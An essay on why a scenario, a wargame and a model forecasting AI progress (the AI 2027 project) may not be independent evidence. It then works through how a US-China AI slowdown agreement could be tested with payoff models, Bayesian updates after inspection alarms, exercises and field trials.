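Suppose a story, an exercise and a model all suggest that a slowdown agreement would hold, and that each is twice as likely to suggest this if the agreement would hold as if it would not. A reader who starts out 50 per cent confident that it would hold should rise to 89 per cent if the three results are independent. If all three rest on one team's guess about how easily inspectors could catch a cheat, they are in effect one piece of evidence, and the reader should rise only to about 67 per cent.

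*AI 2027* and the wargame based on it may not be independent evidence. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most runs end with superintelligence, but they cannot confirm when a superhuman coder will arrive, because the organisers announce that it already has. If the scenario also draws on what happened in such games, part of its agreement with them is circular.

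The games began from the scenario, but how much this overlap matters depends on the claim. The players still decide how governments react after April 2027, and their choices have varied more than the scenario's two endings. The AI Futures Project reports that every run involved cyberattacks, some involved an invasion of Taiwan, and a few involved a third world war. Readers can therefore learn from the games that the scenario leaves out some serious possibilities.

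The work of separate teams can also overlap, as when Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's figures. The *AI 2027* team gave the Centre for Future Generations informal feedback, which may partly explain any resemblance between the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027*.

Disagreement between one team's methods is often more informative than agreement. The AI Futures Project's timelines model moved Kokotajlo's median away from the date in the team's story, which is notable because the team had good reason to want the two to match.

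### Making agreement worth more

The most direct remedy is to give the parts to different people. The AI Futures Project partly did this by asking FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to estimate the inputs to its timelines model. FutureSearch's median was 2032, while the group's own forecasters had medians of 2027 and 2028. The comparison shows how much the result depended on who chose the inputs. It could not expose a mistake in the equations, because both teams used the same ones. FutureSearch did not raise the problems that titotal later found. To test the equations as well, an independent team needs to build its own model.

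Paying critics also helps. Besides paying people to find errors, the group offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and hired a part-time consultant who spent much of a year criticising drafts of *AI 2040*. But a critic who works from a draft starts with the draft's picture of the future, so some teams should start with only the question.

Each team should also write down its premises and where they came from. If the lists for the story, the game and the model all include a six-month American lead taken from the same web page, readers can see that the premise has one source, not three. Before an exercise, the organisers should record what they expect players to do and what result would change their minds. This takes almost no effort, and it would have made the timelines model a real check on the story.

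Military analysts have long tried to combine methods in this way. In *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Peter Perla described a cycle of research in which games, mathematical analysis and field exercises with real forces each raise questions for the others. An analyst might calculate how quickly a fleet can find a submarine, an admiral in a game might refuse to send the fleet there, and a field exercise might show that the sonar works worse than the analyst assumed. The field exercise is important because it adds facts that the analysts and game designers did not invent. There is no equivalent exercise for superintelligence, but inspectors could practise checking a real data centre.

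### A slowdown agreement, step by step

A team studying whether the United States and China would keep an agreement to slow AI development could begin with a game model. With the payoffs used earlier, a mutual slowdown can be stable only if both governments put the risk of disaster from racing above 25 per cent. If both put it at 40 per cent, each should keep to the agreement as long as it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will do the same.

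The team can then work out how much suspicion the agreement would survive. Suppose each government starts 90 per cent confident that the other is honest, and that a cheat has a 60 per cent chance of setting off an inspection alarm in any year. This table shows how confident a government should be after an alarm, depending on how often honest countries set one off. It assumes alarms are independent.

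| Chance of a false alarm in a year | Confidence after one alarm | Confidence after two |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 82% | 69% |

If the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent, the agreement should survive one alarm and collapse after a second. If the two governments put the risk of disaster at only 30 per cent, they would need to be 78 per cent confident in each other, and a single alarm would end the agreement.

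The team can record that prediction before an exercise. The organisers brief two groups of players with these figures, announce an alarm, and ask each player to write down privately how likely the other side is to be cheating. If players abandon the agreement while still 60 per cent confident that the other side is complying, the model is wrong about what they value or how they decide. If they abandon it because their confidence has fallen to 30 per cent, the decision rule may be sound, and the mistake is in assuming that people's confidence changes after an alarm as calculated. Players may also do something the model leaves out, such as preparing in secret to resume training, which the modeller then has to add.

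The exercise can also show that the payoffs are wrong. The model gives each country 3 for a mutual slowdown without specifying what they have agreed. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. If the organisers let players negotiate the terms and most groups fail to agree, whether the countries could reach a deal becomes a more urgent question than whether the deal would survive an alarm. Any of these results would count against using the model for this case, though its arithmetic would still be correct.

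A story can then reveal assumptions built into the exercise, in which the inspectors are already at work and the two leaders are in the same building. A writer who follows the agreement month by month has to say who hired the inspectors, who decides whether an alarm is false, and what happens when a new American president takes office. Timing may be the hardest problem. If the pause began when the two countries signed and the monitoring equipment took two years (the longer of Astral Codex Ten's estimates), the equipment would arrive after cooperation had stopped being worthwhile in Gan's main example.

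The story's writer could have work on the equipment begin before the pause, as in *AI 2040*, or have the countries start with something cruder. *The scramble* recommends a quick interim deal to buy time to develop better verification. Each choice changes the situation players should face, so the organisers would need to rerun the exercise, perhaps with no equipment and an alarm from a spy.

Sometimes the model can help answer a question about the story. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would happen if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on very little computing power. Both governments could then run it secretly, and counting chips would no longer reveal cheating. The reader pointed out that the deal would last only if each government refused to run such an AI even knowing that the other could. With the payoffs used here, neither would refuse if it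 expected the other to run one.

Ordinary evidence can overturn the story's timetable and supply the model's numbers. Engineers can build a prototype monitor to see whether it takes three months or three years. Investigators can try to trace a sample of chips from sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computation used in a training run, which inspectors would check by tracking chips. Researchers can measure how quickly better algorithms would make such a limit obsolete. No trial can measure the risk of disaster, but interviews could show whether officials in Washington and Beijing put it anywhere near 40 per cent.

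Trial inspections at data centres known to be complying would also show how common false alarms are. If the rate turned out to be 2 per cent a year instead of 10, a false alarm early in the agreement, which might have been the story's main crisis, would be unlikely. But the table shows that it would also be more dangerous, because after one alarm a government that trusts its inspectors would drop from 90 to 23 per cent confidence that the other side is complying. The next exercise could test a rule that neither side may act on an alarm until a second team has inspected the site.
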